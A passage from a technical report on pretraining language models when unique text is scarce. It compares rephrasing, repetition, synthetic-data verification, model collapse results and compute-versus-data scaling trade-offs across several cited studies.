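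Much of the advantage of megadocuments comes from longer training. With 32 generated texts per document, models trained on either kind of megadocument could make 32 passes over the original text and take 90% of their training data from the synthetic stream before overfitting. That is five times as many training steps as ordinary rephrasing allowed. With the training settings that suited ordinary rephrasing, megadocuments still helped, but their lead no longer grew with the number of generated texts.

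The gains also add to those from ensembles. The loss of an ensemble trained on real text alone would approach 3.31 nats as more students were added, and all three synthetic methods lowered that limit by at least 0.12 nats. Distillation from a model trained on the same text did not lower it.

### Five times the effective tokens, or one and a half

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) reports much larger multiples. Its student models had 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, each with two unique tokens per parameter, a tenth of the Chinchilla ratio. A 1-billion-parameter generator produced both close rewrites and new formats such as questions and answers.

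Their method differs from others in training the generator by reinforcement learning, with rewards for text that is well written, faithful to the source and useful to the student. To estimate usefulness, they briefly train the student on a reference set of instruction tasks and check whether its loss on the generated text falls. If it does, training on the generated text should help with the reference tasks. Whenever the student stops improving, they update the generator and produce a new batch.

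Yu and Xiong define effective tokens as the amount of fresh text that gives the same average accuracy on nine tests after a single pass.

| Student | Unique text | Effective tokens, repetition | Effective tokens, their method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 0.8B | 6.6B | 34.1B | 5.2 |
| 1.1B | 2.2B | 15.5B | 57.4B | 3.7 |
| 2B | 4B | 21.8B | 73.9B | 3.4 |

The gain is much smaller when measured by held-out loss. For the 1.1-billion-parameter student, loss on DCLM text fell from 2.855 nats with repetition to 2.771 with the generated text. By Kim and colleagues' conversion, that drop is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much text, whereas test accuracy implies 3.7 times. The conversion is rough because the models and tokenizers differ, but it makes the two studies' estimates similar. The usefulness reward may also widen the gap between the loss and accuracy estimates, since it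 favours text that resembles instruction tasks.

The improvement is still real and extends beyond question answering. Loss also fell on two other text collections, and accuracy rose from 36% to 40% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. But a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 is a better supported estimate of how far rephrasing stretches a corpus than a factor of five, because it refers to the quantity that scaling laws predict.

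### When repetition beats paraphrasing

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin and colleagues fitted their law for repeated text, whose ceiling shrinks with scale, to paraphrased text. They had SmolLM2 1.7B write up to 16 versions of each document, as questions, math problems, encyclopedia text, FAQs or tables. They then trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters for one pass over the originals and paraphrases combined.

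R*, the most that paraphrasing can add as a multiple of the unique text, follows the same formula as for repetition, but with ln K = 30.50, ρ = −1.52 and σ = −1.30. These exponents are about three times as large in magnitude as those for repetition. The table shows both fits at 20 unique tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | R*, paraphrasing | R*, repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 30M | 35 | 13.6 |
| 100M | 7.4 | 8.3 |
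| 600M | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 7B (extrapolated) | 0.03 | 1.5 |

The two strategies cross at about 90 million parameters. At 7 billion, unlimited paraphrasing would add only 3% to the effective data. But by the same formula, paraphrasing would roughly double the effective data of a 7-billion-parameter model if there were only two unique tokens per parameter. The paper's introduction calls paraphrasing ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or for large data budgets, which conflicts with its recommendations, where paraphrasing is ineffective only when both conditions hold.

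The evidence mostly suggests that the generator's small size did not cause this result. Niklaus and colleagues found that the same model produced better training text than any other family they tested, and that generators up to 16 times its size did not help. But they compared test scores, whereas Qin and colleagues fitted held-out loss. In Kang's study, the 3-billion-parameter generator led to worse held-out loss than the 8-billion-parameter one, so size may explain part of the result.

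A generator's faithfulness to its source may matter more than its size. In Yu and Xiong's study, reinforcement learning raised the share of reformatted texts that were faithful to the original from 35% to 96%. Without this training, their method's advantage over repetition was 2.1-fold rather than 5.2-fold. The generator had 1 billion parameters in both cases.

A likelier explanation is that the student model trained on each original document only once, while the repetition runs used the originals many times. With 16 paraphrases per document, most of the student's training text was synthetic. A developer can combine the two strategies. Kim and colleagues repeated the real text and added rewrites, and found that much of the benefit depended on the real text.

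The form of the fitted law also gives reason for doubt. Multiplied out, it becomes R* = K·U^(−1.52)·N^0.22, so the decline comes entirely from the size of the corpus. Doubling the corpus lowers the total effective tokens that paraphrasing can add by about 30%, which is odd because a developer could choose to paraphrase only half of the larger corpus. The law may reflect the harm from filling a long training run with tables and lists of questions.

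Most of the favourable results at fixed data do not contradict the law. Kim's 300-million-parameter student had less than one unique token per parameter, and Yu and Xiong's students had two. At those ratios, the law also predicts that paraphrasing helps all but the 2-billion-parameter student. With the corpus fixed, it implies a slightly larger benefit for larger students. When Kim and colleagues moved to 1.5 billion parameters, the improvement in loss did grow, by at least 0.06 nats.

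The clearer conflict is with the *BeyondWeb* experiment. Its 1-billion-parameter model had about ten unique tokens per parameter, and rewriting easily beat a second pass. That result again rests on test accuracy. None of these studies measured held-out loss for a model with at least 7 billion parameters trained on both repeated and rephrased text, so the extrapolation remains untested.

### The cost of generation

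Generating a token takes about two operations per generator parameter, and training on it takes about six per student parameter. If the generator has G parameters, the student has N, and the student reads each synthetic token e times, then

generation compute / training compute on the synthetic text ≈ G/(3Ne)

The ratio is large when a big generator produces text for a small student, as in most experiments. Suppose a generator with 7 billion parameters, as in Kang's main runs, produces a third of the training text, the student trains on it once, and the speed-up is 5- to 10-fold before counting the compute used for generation.

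| Student | Generation compute relative to all training compute | Speed-up after counting generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100M | 7.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| 1B | 0.78 | 2.8 to 5.6 |
| 10B | 0.08 | 4.6 to 9.3 |
| 100B | 0.008 | 5.0 to 9.9 |

The compute used to generate the rephrased text cancels the whole gain for the smallest student but is negligible for the largest. The generator also has to process each source document before rewriting it, which roughly doubles the generation compute if the source and output have the same length and the generator reprocesses the source for every rewrite.

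Omitting generation compute overstates the benefit of paraphrasing most in the results of Qin and colleagues. They leave it out because generation can run separately from training, which saves time but not compute. Their law favours paraphrasing at the Chinchilla ratio only for the smallest students. For a student with 30 million parameters, generating one token with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes 19 times as much compute as training on it. With the compute needed to generate and train on one paraphrased token, the student could instead train on about 20 repeated tokens. For a student with 600 million parameters, generation takes about as much compute as training.

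In the study by Kim and colleagues, writing 3.7 billion tokens took about 6×10^19 FLOP, more than twice the 2.3×10^19 used to train the student on the mixture. The total is about 14 times the compute needed to train the model on real text alone for 16 passes. Using that compute to train 14 such models and averaging their predictions would give a loss of roughly 3.33 nats, lower than the 3.41 from rephrasing. The ensemble would take 14 times as much compute to run, though, while the student trained on rephrased text takes no more than a single model trained on real text. The study looks for the best result with unlimited compute, so the extra compute does not undermine it, but the 1.48 figure is not a gain at equal compute.

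Operation counts still understate the machine time needed, because generating text one token at a time uses processors inefficiently. In Niklaus's pipeline, SmolLM2 generated about 9,200 tokens per second on an Nvidia H100, or about 3×10^13 operations per second for the generated tokens. Yu and Xiong's figures imply that training their student models ran at about seven times that rate on the same type of chip.

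Reusing the synthetic text reduces the compute required. Yu and Xiong report using 614 GPU-hours for the 1.1-billion-parameter student, including 19% for training the generator and producing text. By their figures, repetition alone, run until it stopped helping, would have taken about 340 GPU-hours. Many models can also share one dataset. Niklaus and colleagues produced FinePhrase, an open collection of 486 billion rephrased tokens, in about 14,700 GPU-hours.

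Generating rephrased text takes little compute compared with training a frontier model. In a Chinchilla-ratio run of 10^26 FLOP on 18 trillion tokens, generating 30% of the tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would take less than 0.1% of the training compute. Even a generator as large as the model being trained would add only 10%. At that scale, whether to rephrase depends almost entirely on how valuable the text is for training.

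### What developers disclose

Several large developers have adopted rephrasing. According to *BeyondWeb*, Moonshot AI (Kimi K2), Alibaba (Qwen 2.5), xAI (Grok) and OpenAI (GPT-5) reported substantial use of it or meaningful gains from it. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in that account, but Niklaus and colleagues also write that several recent models, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and Qwen 3, used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining.

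Nvidia's public Nemotron-CC collection includes 1.5 trillion tokens of rewritten high-quality pages, about 8% of what a 10^26 FLOP training run needs at the Chinchilla ratio. Arcee AI trained its AFM-4.5B model on 7 trillion tokens that DatologyAI curated, partly with *BeyondWeb*'s rephrasing method.

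## Where synthetic text gains or loses information

Rephrasing can stretch a corpus by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8, although a faithful rewrite adds no facts. A model's output provably cannot contain more information about the world than its training data did. Synthetic text can still help a student model if the generator trained on more text than the student, if computation brings out what the corpus only implies, or if an outside check rejects false output. When none of these conditions holds, training on synthetic text tends to lose information.

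### What the data processing inequality rules out

The theorem is about mutual information. I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training. Let X be whatever the model should learn about, D the training text and Z the trained model. If training uses no information about X other than D, then

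I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

This is the data processing inequality. To prove it, split the information that D and Z together give about X in two ways:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

The second term on the left is the information the model adds for someone who already has D, and it is zero by assumption. The last term can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;D). Random choices during training or sampling don't change this limit, because they have nothing to do with X.

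The same argument covers a chain of models. If each one learns only from text that the previous one wrote, information about X can stay the same or fall from one model to the next, but never rise. An outside signal S raises the limit:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D)

The last term counts only what S adds to D. Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic data improves a model only when such a signal is present. This is a stronger claim than the theorem proves, because the theorem only sets an upper limit, and most trained models are well below it. In self-distillation, a student with access to the original corpus can outperform its teacher with no outside signal, because the teacher extracted only part of what the corpus contains.

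### Information that is present but hard to extract

The prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97. Because the number determines its factors, a page that lists them beside it contains no more information, by the usual measure, than the number alone. But a reader who can't factor numbers can learn the factors from that page.

Mutual information ignores this difference because it assumes unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with limited compute can extract from data. The area between a model's loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate, since a long, steady fall in loss means that the model is learning a lot.

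One experiment trained language models on simple programs that update a row of 64 cells, each on or off, by a fixed rule. The models had to predict the row after 48 updates. They learned rule 15 almost at once. Rule 30 produced output that looked random, and the loss never fell. With rule 54, the loss kept falling as compute increased. The three programs are almost identical but gave very different results, so the value of computed data depends heavily on the process that produces it. The order in which the data is presented also matters. Chess records that gave the final position before the moves had higher epiplexity (more structure that a model with limited compute can learn) than the same records with the moves first, provided the model had enough compute.

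Epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task. Computation can also derive only what the data implies. DeepMind's AlphaZero used computation to learn superhuman chess from the rules alone, but no amount of reasoning over a corpus will reveal a lake's depth if the corpus contains no clue to it.

### Knowledge imported from the generator

In Kim and colleagues' test of rephrasing, the generator came from a family of models that Meta had trained on about 75,000 times as much text as the student's corpus contained. The student gains whatever information the generator adds from that text, but this transfer doesn't increase the total supply of unique data. A developer who has already trained on all the available text has no better-informed generator to use. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* that a student's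 gains level off as it approaches its teacher's performance.

Facts added by the generator do not seem to explain most of the benefit of rephrasing, since larger generators can store far more facts but brought little extra benefit. Text that relies more on the generator's own knowledge also does worse. When Niklaus and colleagues compared existing datasets, models trained on Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written textbooks and stories, scored 10.33, against 11.82 for those trained on filtered web text. Kang and colleagues found that textbook-style synthetic text often made models worse, even when mixed with plenty of natural text.

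A generator can add more than facts, however. Yu and Xiong rewarded their generators for staying faithful to the source, and their 1.1- and 2-billion-parameter students scored higher than students trained on the same amount of unique text. Both generators started from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, which had already learned from far more text than the students had. Even a faithful rewrite reflects what that model had learned about grammar and about which details make a good question.

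### Links between documents

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by training the generator on the student's own corpus. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so a model may learn little from the fact that a research paper and a piece of code describe the same method. The researchers found pairs of similar documents, trained the generator to write the second from the first, and used it to generate new documents from the whole corpus. To do this well, the generator has to infer what the paired documents have in common.

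They tested the method on models with 3 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

| Training text | 200B tokens processed, 10B unique | 1T tokens processed, 50B unique |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Original and generated text | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| Far more unique text | 53.2% | 57.1% |

The generated documents gave a little under half the gain from having far more unique text. The paper describes the last row as having 20 times as much unique text, but the larger run had only 482 billion distinct tokens available, slightly under 10 times as much. On held-out web text, the method achieved about half of the possible improvement in perplexity in the smaller experiment and only a sixth in the larger one.

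Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of generated documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. One source text, a guide to San Diego coffeehouses, said Café Lestat's baristas couldn't make a good espresso, but a document generated from it called the café a stand-out and its baristas amazing. The student can learn more about how reviews work from such a document while also learning something untrue about the café.

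### Inferred reasoning steps

Published text leaves out much of the thinking behind it. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write the missing background and reasoning for each passage in 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with a budget of 8 billion tokens for each version. The table gives scores on MATH, a set of competition problems.

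| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7% |
| Original text, rephrased | 11.1% |
| 8B different tokens | 11.2% |
| Original text, rephrased with reasoning steps | 19.4% |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4% |

The inferred thoughts were worth more than 16 times as much fresh text, but much of that gain probably came from GPT-4o-mini, which could already solve many such problems and showed the student how in its explanations.

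A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of computation. After a warm start on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts about a separate 240 million tokens, TinyLlama wrote its own thoughts for a fixed corpus of 1.92 billion. It generated four candidates for each passage, and the researchers picked one at random with probability proportional to

w = p(z, x)/q(z|x)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the thought z and the passage x together, and q is the probability of writing that thought after seeing the passage. A plausible thought that makes the real passage easier to predict gets a high weight, so the human text serves as a check on the synthetic text. The researchers restarted from the original TinyLlama, trained it on the selected thoughts and repeated the process. MATH scores rose for three rounds, while gains on GSM8K, a set of easier problems, levelled off after the second.

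### Verdicts from outside

A proof checker, a set of program tests or a laboratory experiment can reject what a model has written. A pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit of information, and it provides the full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a verdict provides about 0.08 bits on average.

The axioms determine whether a proof is valid, so a proof checker performs a computation that the model can't yet do reliably. An experiment, by contrast, can supply a fact that no computation on the corpus would produce. Both the checker and the experiment can improve a learner with limited compute.

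The simplest way to use a verifier's verdicts is to generate many answers, keep those that pass and train on them. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated training on filtered output and finds that the model eventually converges to the verifier's knowledge, and that stricter filtering changes only how fast this happens. This limit is harmless when the verifier is a sound proof checker, but when it is another language model, the model being trained learns the verifier's mistakes.

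The judge also has to stay fixed. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own verdicts about the same set of answers. The judge became stricter each round until it rejected nearly everything.

### Reinforcement learning as a source of training signal

Reinforcement learning uses verdicts on failures as well as successes. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker gives each attempt a reward r, and training adjusts the parameters in proportion to the average of

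(r − b)·∇log π(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to problem x, ∇ gives the direction in which changing the parameters raises that probability fastest, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. If two of eight attempts are right, b is 0.25. Each correct attempt then gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to produce the correct answers. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and these attempts don't change the model.

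This turns compute into training signal without new human text, but an attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most one bit. Li and colleagues argue that this bit is unusually relevant. If a problem has M acceptable solutions, a model that imitates one of them uses up to log₂M bits to learn which one the author happened to write, while a verdict only separates acceptable answers from the rest. But their comparison undervalues written solutions, which can teach a model to solve problems it would otherwise never get right. A developer also needs a supply of checkable problems that the model sometimes solves, and that supply can run short, as text can.

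The evidence on how far the gains spread is limited, and some of it is second-hand. Li and colleagues describe JudgeRLVR, a 2026 study that trained a judge only on whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. In code, logic and general reasoning, this judge outperformed judges trained with rewards specific to each domain. In another study they cite, training a model to give shorter correct solutions in mathematics also shortened its reasoning in code and general question answering, without lowering accuracy. These results suggest that general habits, such as checking an answer, can spread, but they don't show that rewards in mathematics teach a model history or improve its prose.

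When answers can't be checked exactly, a language model can score them against written criteria. Li and colleagues had one such judge score 1,000 answers 16 times each, and it gave the same verdict all 16 times for only 24% of them. Reinforcement learning with this judge still generalised well, probably because random errors average out.

Systematic errors in the training data can mislead a model that is learning to judge answers. In one experiment, all the correct examples came from one family of models and all the wrong ones from a family that writes shorter answers. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its reward kept rising after its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving, and the problem was not visible in its written reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that progress is fastest in mathematics, code and formal reasoning, where reliable checks are available.

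### Model collapse in a small example

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences, one of which mentions a rare orchid. A model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences, each with a 0.1% chance of mentioning the orchid. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, a second model trained only on those sentences will never mention the orchid, and neither will any later model if each trains only on the previous one's output. The probability that the orchid has disappeared rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

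The spread of a distribution shrinks in a similar way. If you fit a bell curve to ten numbers, draw ten new numbers from the curve, and repeat, the variance typically falls by about 11% each round, leaving a tenth of the original variance after 20 rounds.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term model collapse for the loss of information when models train on earlier models' output. Rare events disappear first, and later models converge on a narrow distribution that may look little like the original. They prove that if a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to a fixed number of samples from the previous fit, its variance eventually reaches zero. They also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then on its own successive outputs. Perplexity was 34 for the model trained on real text, and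 it worsened by 20 to 28 points when later training included none of that text. When they kept a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so this probably removed many rare ones.

### Keeping the real data

Developers usually keep their old text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation against adding new synthetic data to all the earlier data. For linear regression, they calculated the error exactly. When data accumulates, generation i contributes 1/i of the training set, so its random error adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of 1/i² never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the error relative to the first model's.

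| Generation | Synthetic data replaces old data | Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | Real and synthetic data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

Keeping the real data prevents collapse, but in this setting the synthetic data never helps. By generation 100, the training set is 100 times its original size and the error is 63% higher than it was at the start. With that much fresh real data, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of its original value.

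Language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters followed a similar pattern. Held-out loss rose over the generations when synthetic text replaced the old text, and stayed level or fell when it was added to the old text. The "real" text was TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These stories have fewer rare facts to lose than web text does.

Bounded error is a weaker result than continued improvement. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, ask what synthetic text does to scaling laws. They assume that the frequency of an item falls as a power of its rank, as with words. A generator trained on T₀ real examples misses most items rarer than about one in T₀. A student trained on T examples of its output then has an error of roughly

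T^(−c) + T₀^(−c)

where c depends on how quickly frequencies fall. However large T becomes, the second term remains, so unlimited output from the generator is worth about as much as its original T₀ examples. After n generations that term is n times as large. If a share s of the student's data is real, the plateau eventually ends and the error falls as (sT)^(−c), as though only the real examples counted.

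*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by an overlapping group, is more pessimistic. It shows that in a regression setting, larger training sets can stop improving the model when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic, because more data averages out random noise but not a consistent error in the synthetic part. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound, which allows progress to stop. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, some of which conflict. Kang and colleagues saw no such failure at the scales they tested when they mixed rephrased text into pretraining, although they studied only one round of generation.

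In later theoretical work, the source of the data matters more than whether it is synthetic. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) shows that if some fresh real data keeps arriving, repeated training can avoid collapse and even recover the true distribution under certain conditions. The share of real data can shrink over time if the samples are large enough. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if that data traces back only to stable sources.

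### How much of the web AI writes

The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. A detection model found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the July 2026 pages. In the first half of 2026 the share was 9.4% on .com sites, up from 1.1% in late 2022, and about 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

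The detector flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pew Research Center cautions that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random sample. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably false alarms. In a cross-check, it agreed with a more accurate commercial version on 96% of pages. The figures count pages, not tokens, and can include pages that a person wrote and AI edited.

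The web therefore looks more like accumulation than replacement, especially since Common Crawl keeps snapshots going back to 2008. If the theory in *A Tale of Tails* applied directly, a corpus with 10% synthetic text would in the long run be worth about 10% less than its size suggests. The effect on new supply is larger. If web text grew 3% a year and 35% of new text were synthetic, people would contribute only about 2 percentage points of that growth.

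AI-written pages also differ from the unfiltered output used in most collapse experiments. People choose what to ask for, correct some mistakes and decide what to publish, which can add information the model didn't have.

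## Whether capability remains a function of compute

Repetition, stronger weight decay, rephrasing and verified synthetic data all let a developer use compute in place of some fresh text. How much text compute can replace depends on corpus size, model size and the training method. This matters for compute-based forecasts of AI progress, because they rely on a given amount of compute producing a predictable amount of capability.

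### Two inputs instead of one

With unlimited fresh text, the lowest loss a developer can reach depends only on compute, and is written L(C). With U unique tokens, it is L(C, U), the minimum over every model size, number of epochs and training method that uses at most C FLOP and only those U tokens. The two are equal as long as the best single-pass run needs no more than U tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio, that holds up to C = 0.3U², or 1.2×10^26 FLOP for 20 trillion tokens. Above that point, two developers with the same compute and different corpora can get different losses.

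An equal-loss curve shows the trade-off by joining all the combinations of unique text and compute that give the same loss. With unique text on the horizontal axis and compute on the vertical axis, the curve is flat on the right, where text is plentiful, because extra text doesn't help a developer who lacks the compute to train on it. Further left, the curve climbs because the developer has to make up for missing text with more compute. It eventually becomes vertical, and with any less text, no amount of compute reaches that loss.

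The exchange rate is C′/C, where C is the compute needed to reach a given loss with plentiful text and C′ is the compute needed to reach it with scarce text. An exchange rate of 1.5 means that reaching the same loss takes 50% more compute when text is scarce.

### What repetition costs at a fixed model size

The simplest case keeps the model size fixed and uses the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. Two runs then have the same loss when they have the same effective data. A run of R epochs processes RU tokens, so its compute relative to the fresh-data run that it matches is

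C′/C = R/(1 + R*(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*)))

With R* = 15, a four-epoch run takes 7.6% more compute than the matching fresh-data run. A 16-epoch run takes 53% more, and a 40-epoch run takes 2.7 times as much.

A developer who knows the size of the shortage can solve for the number of epochs instead. If the fresh-data run would read k times as much text as the developer has, the number of epochs needed is

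R = 1 − R*·ln(1 − (k − 1)/R*)

| Text available, as a share of what the fresh-data run reads | Epochs needed | Compute relative to the fresh-data run |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.0 | 1.02 |
| 1/4 | 4.3 | 1.09 |
| 1/8 | 10.4 | 1.30 |
| 1/12 | 20.8 | 1.74 |
| 1/15 | 41.6 | 2.8 |
| 1/16 or less | No number is enough | – |

The compute needed to make up for lost unique text rises quickly with the number of epochs. Offsetting the loss of another 1% of the unique text takes 0.14% more compute at four epochs, 0.8% more at 16, and 4% more at 40.

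These figures are probably too low even at four epochs. In Muennighoff and colleagues' largest comparison, the four-epoch model processed 178 billion tokens to match about 146 billion fresh ones. That is about 22% more, which is roughly three times the increase the formula gives. This estimate relies on their constants for fresh text, which fit their own single-epoch runs poorly.

The formula also leaves out the half of their law that discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the corpus. Suppose a developer has a quarter of the text that a balanced fresh-data run would read, and can choose any model size. Under the complete law, the way to match that run with the least compute is to train a model of about the same size for five or six epochs, which takes about 38% more compute than the balanced run. No amount of compute can match a balanced run that reads more than about ten times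 the available text.

That limit depends heavily on how the law treats large models. Lovelace and colleagues' refit suggests that excess parameters lose almost no value. If so, and if the other constants stayed the same, the limit would be more than 100 times the available text, although approaching it would take an enormous model.

### The same curves under rival laws

The table gives compute relative to the matching fresh-data run at a fixed model size. The Lovelace column uses that paper's four-parameter penalty for a 250-million-parameter model trained on 200 million unique tokens. The columns for *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, by Qin and colleagues, assume 20 unique tokens per parameter.

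| Epochs | Muennighoff, R* = 15 | Lovelace, 250M parameters | Qin, 600M parameters | Qin, 7B parameters (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 1.86 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 5.8 | 3.27 | 6.5 |
| Most fresh text that repetition can match | 16U | 4.9U | 5.0U | 2.5U |

The laws differ by tens of percentage points at four epochs and by a factor of four at 16. The last column is the least certain. When Qin and colleagues fitted their law to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the runs with 60 million to 600 million, the typical error was about 8% of the loss, far larger than the differences in loss that determine whether a fourth epoch is worthwhile.

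The penalty law changes the shape of the curve as well as its steepness. In the Lovelace example, 16 epochs give about the same loss as three, so two very different amounts of compute lead to about the same result. A sensible developer would use the smaller amount. L(C, U) is therefore defined for up to C FLOP instead of exactly C, and it becomes flat in C once further training would raise the loss.

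Chai and Xiong estimate how much compute can be spent on a fixed set of text before more stops lowering loss. Their fitted loss is lowest at 2.6×10^18 FLOP for 500 million unique tokens and at 9.9×10^18 FLOP for 1 billion, the latter with a 297-million-parameter model trained for 5.6 epochs. Both are about 40 times the compute needed to train a model of compute-optimal size for one epoch on the same text. If that multiple held for 20 trillion unique tokens, extra compute would keep lowering loss until about 4×10^27 FLOP.

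The location of the minimum is uncertain even in their experiments. For 500 million tokens, the formula gives a minimum at 164 million parameters, but they measured the lowest loss at 361 million, the largest model on the grid. They also trained without weight decay, and point out that the minimum depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues used strong weight decay and found no such minimum over the range of model sizes they tested.

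Qin and colleagues map loss against compute and text for a 30-million-parameter model and trace the path along which loss falls fastest. When compute and text are both scarce, the path runs mostly towards more compute. It then turns towards equal growth in the two, and finally reaches a region where extra compute lowers loss only a little and fresh text matters most. They find a similar path at 370 million parameters.

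This path is called the best allocation of resources, but it is based on steepness on a chart, which does not reflect prices. If a tenfold increase in compute costs less than a tenfold increase in good text, a developer should buy more compute than the path indicates.

### Whether effective compute can absorb the difference

A forecaster can argue that data efficiency is a kind of algorithmic progress. Effective compute is already defined as physical compute multiplied by gains in efficiency, so a method that gets more out of each token could increase that multiplier.

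The reply is exactly right under one condition. Suppose that a new method makes every token worth m tokens at no extra cost in compute. The Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(mD)^β

If M = mD, the constraint ND = C/6 becomes NM = mC/6. This is the original problem with mC in place of C, so the lowest loss is L(mC), and the method lowers loss exactly as much as an m-fold increase in compute would. A single pass over U tokens also supports a model m times as large, so the developer can use m times as much physical compute, or m² times as much effective compute, before text runs short.

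Most methods that get more out of a fixed corpus use a lot of compute to do it. A single multiplier can't describe their benefit, because it depends on whether the developer is short of text or compute. For example, the five-model ensemble of Kim and colleagues was worth 3.75 times as much text, but training it took nearly 50 times the compute of the standard model.

The forecaster could instead define effective compute as the compute needed to reach the same loss with unlimited fresh text. This definition always gives a value, but that value only restates the loss. For a fixed corpus, the multiplier from physical to effective compute then falls as physical compute grows. Under the complete law of Muennighoff and colleagues, unlimited repetition of a corpus is worth at most about 93 times the compute of a single balanced pass over it. For 20 trillion tokens, this caps effective compute at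 about 10^28 FLOP, however much physical compute the run uses.

A forecast therefore needs multipliers that stay roughly constant as compute and text change. Kim and colleagues' fits are the best evidence that some multipliers do, but the fits cover only an eightfold range of corpus sizes.

Other results suggest the opposite. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, strong weight decay more than doubled the text needed on a single pass over plentiful data, but on a small corpus it reached losses that the usual setting did not match at any budget they tried. The multiplier for strong weight decay therefore ranges from less than half to close to infinite. Diffusion models show a similar reversal, pulling ahead only after many passes.

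These reversals mostly occur when the ratio of compute to text changes. A multiplier might well stay constant if model size and unique text grow together. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, which held unique tokens per parameter fixed, the best number of epochs barely changed on web text. But unique text cannot grow when the corpus is fixed.

### A run with 25 times too little text

Vladimir Nesov considers how a severe data shortage might affect a training run of 5×10^29 FLOP, about 5,000 times the bound on most of Anthropic's 2026 models. He assumes a very sparse model with 30 times as many total as active parameters, and a best ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter. With unlimited text, a developer would train 19 trillion active parameters on 4,500 trillion tokens. Nesov thinks a developer might find 180 trillion unique tokens, half of them from sources other than text, which leaves a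 25-fold shortage.

Nesov takes his remedy from small runs by Lovelace and colleagues, which suggest splitting the data shortage evenly between model size and epochs. The model becomes five times as large, with 93 trillion active parameters, and trains for five epochs. Compute stays the same because the larger model processes a fifth as many tokens. Nesov warns that evidence from runs of around 10^19 FLOP is not very convincing ten orders of magnitude higher.

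The laws for repeated text allow a rough estimate of how much such a run would lose. The estimate assumes equal exponents of 0.34 for parameters and data, and equal penalties for both in the run with unlimited text. With R* = 15, Nesov's run would match a fresh-data run that used 37% of its compute. Under Qin and colleagues' law, it would match one that used about 4%. The developer would use 625 times as much physical compute as a single balanced pass over the same 180 trillion tokens, and get between 24 and 230 times as much effective compute.

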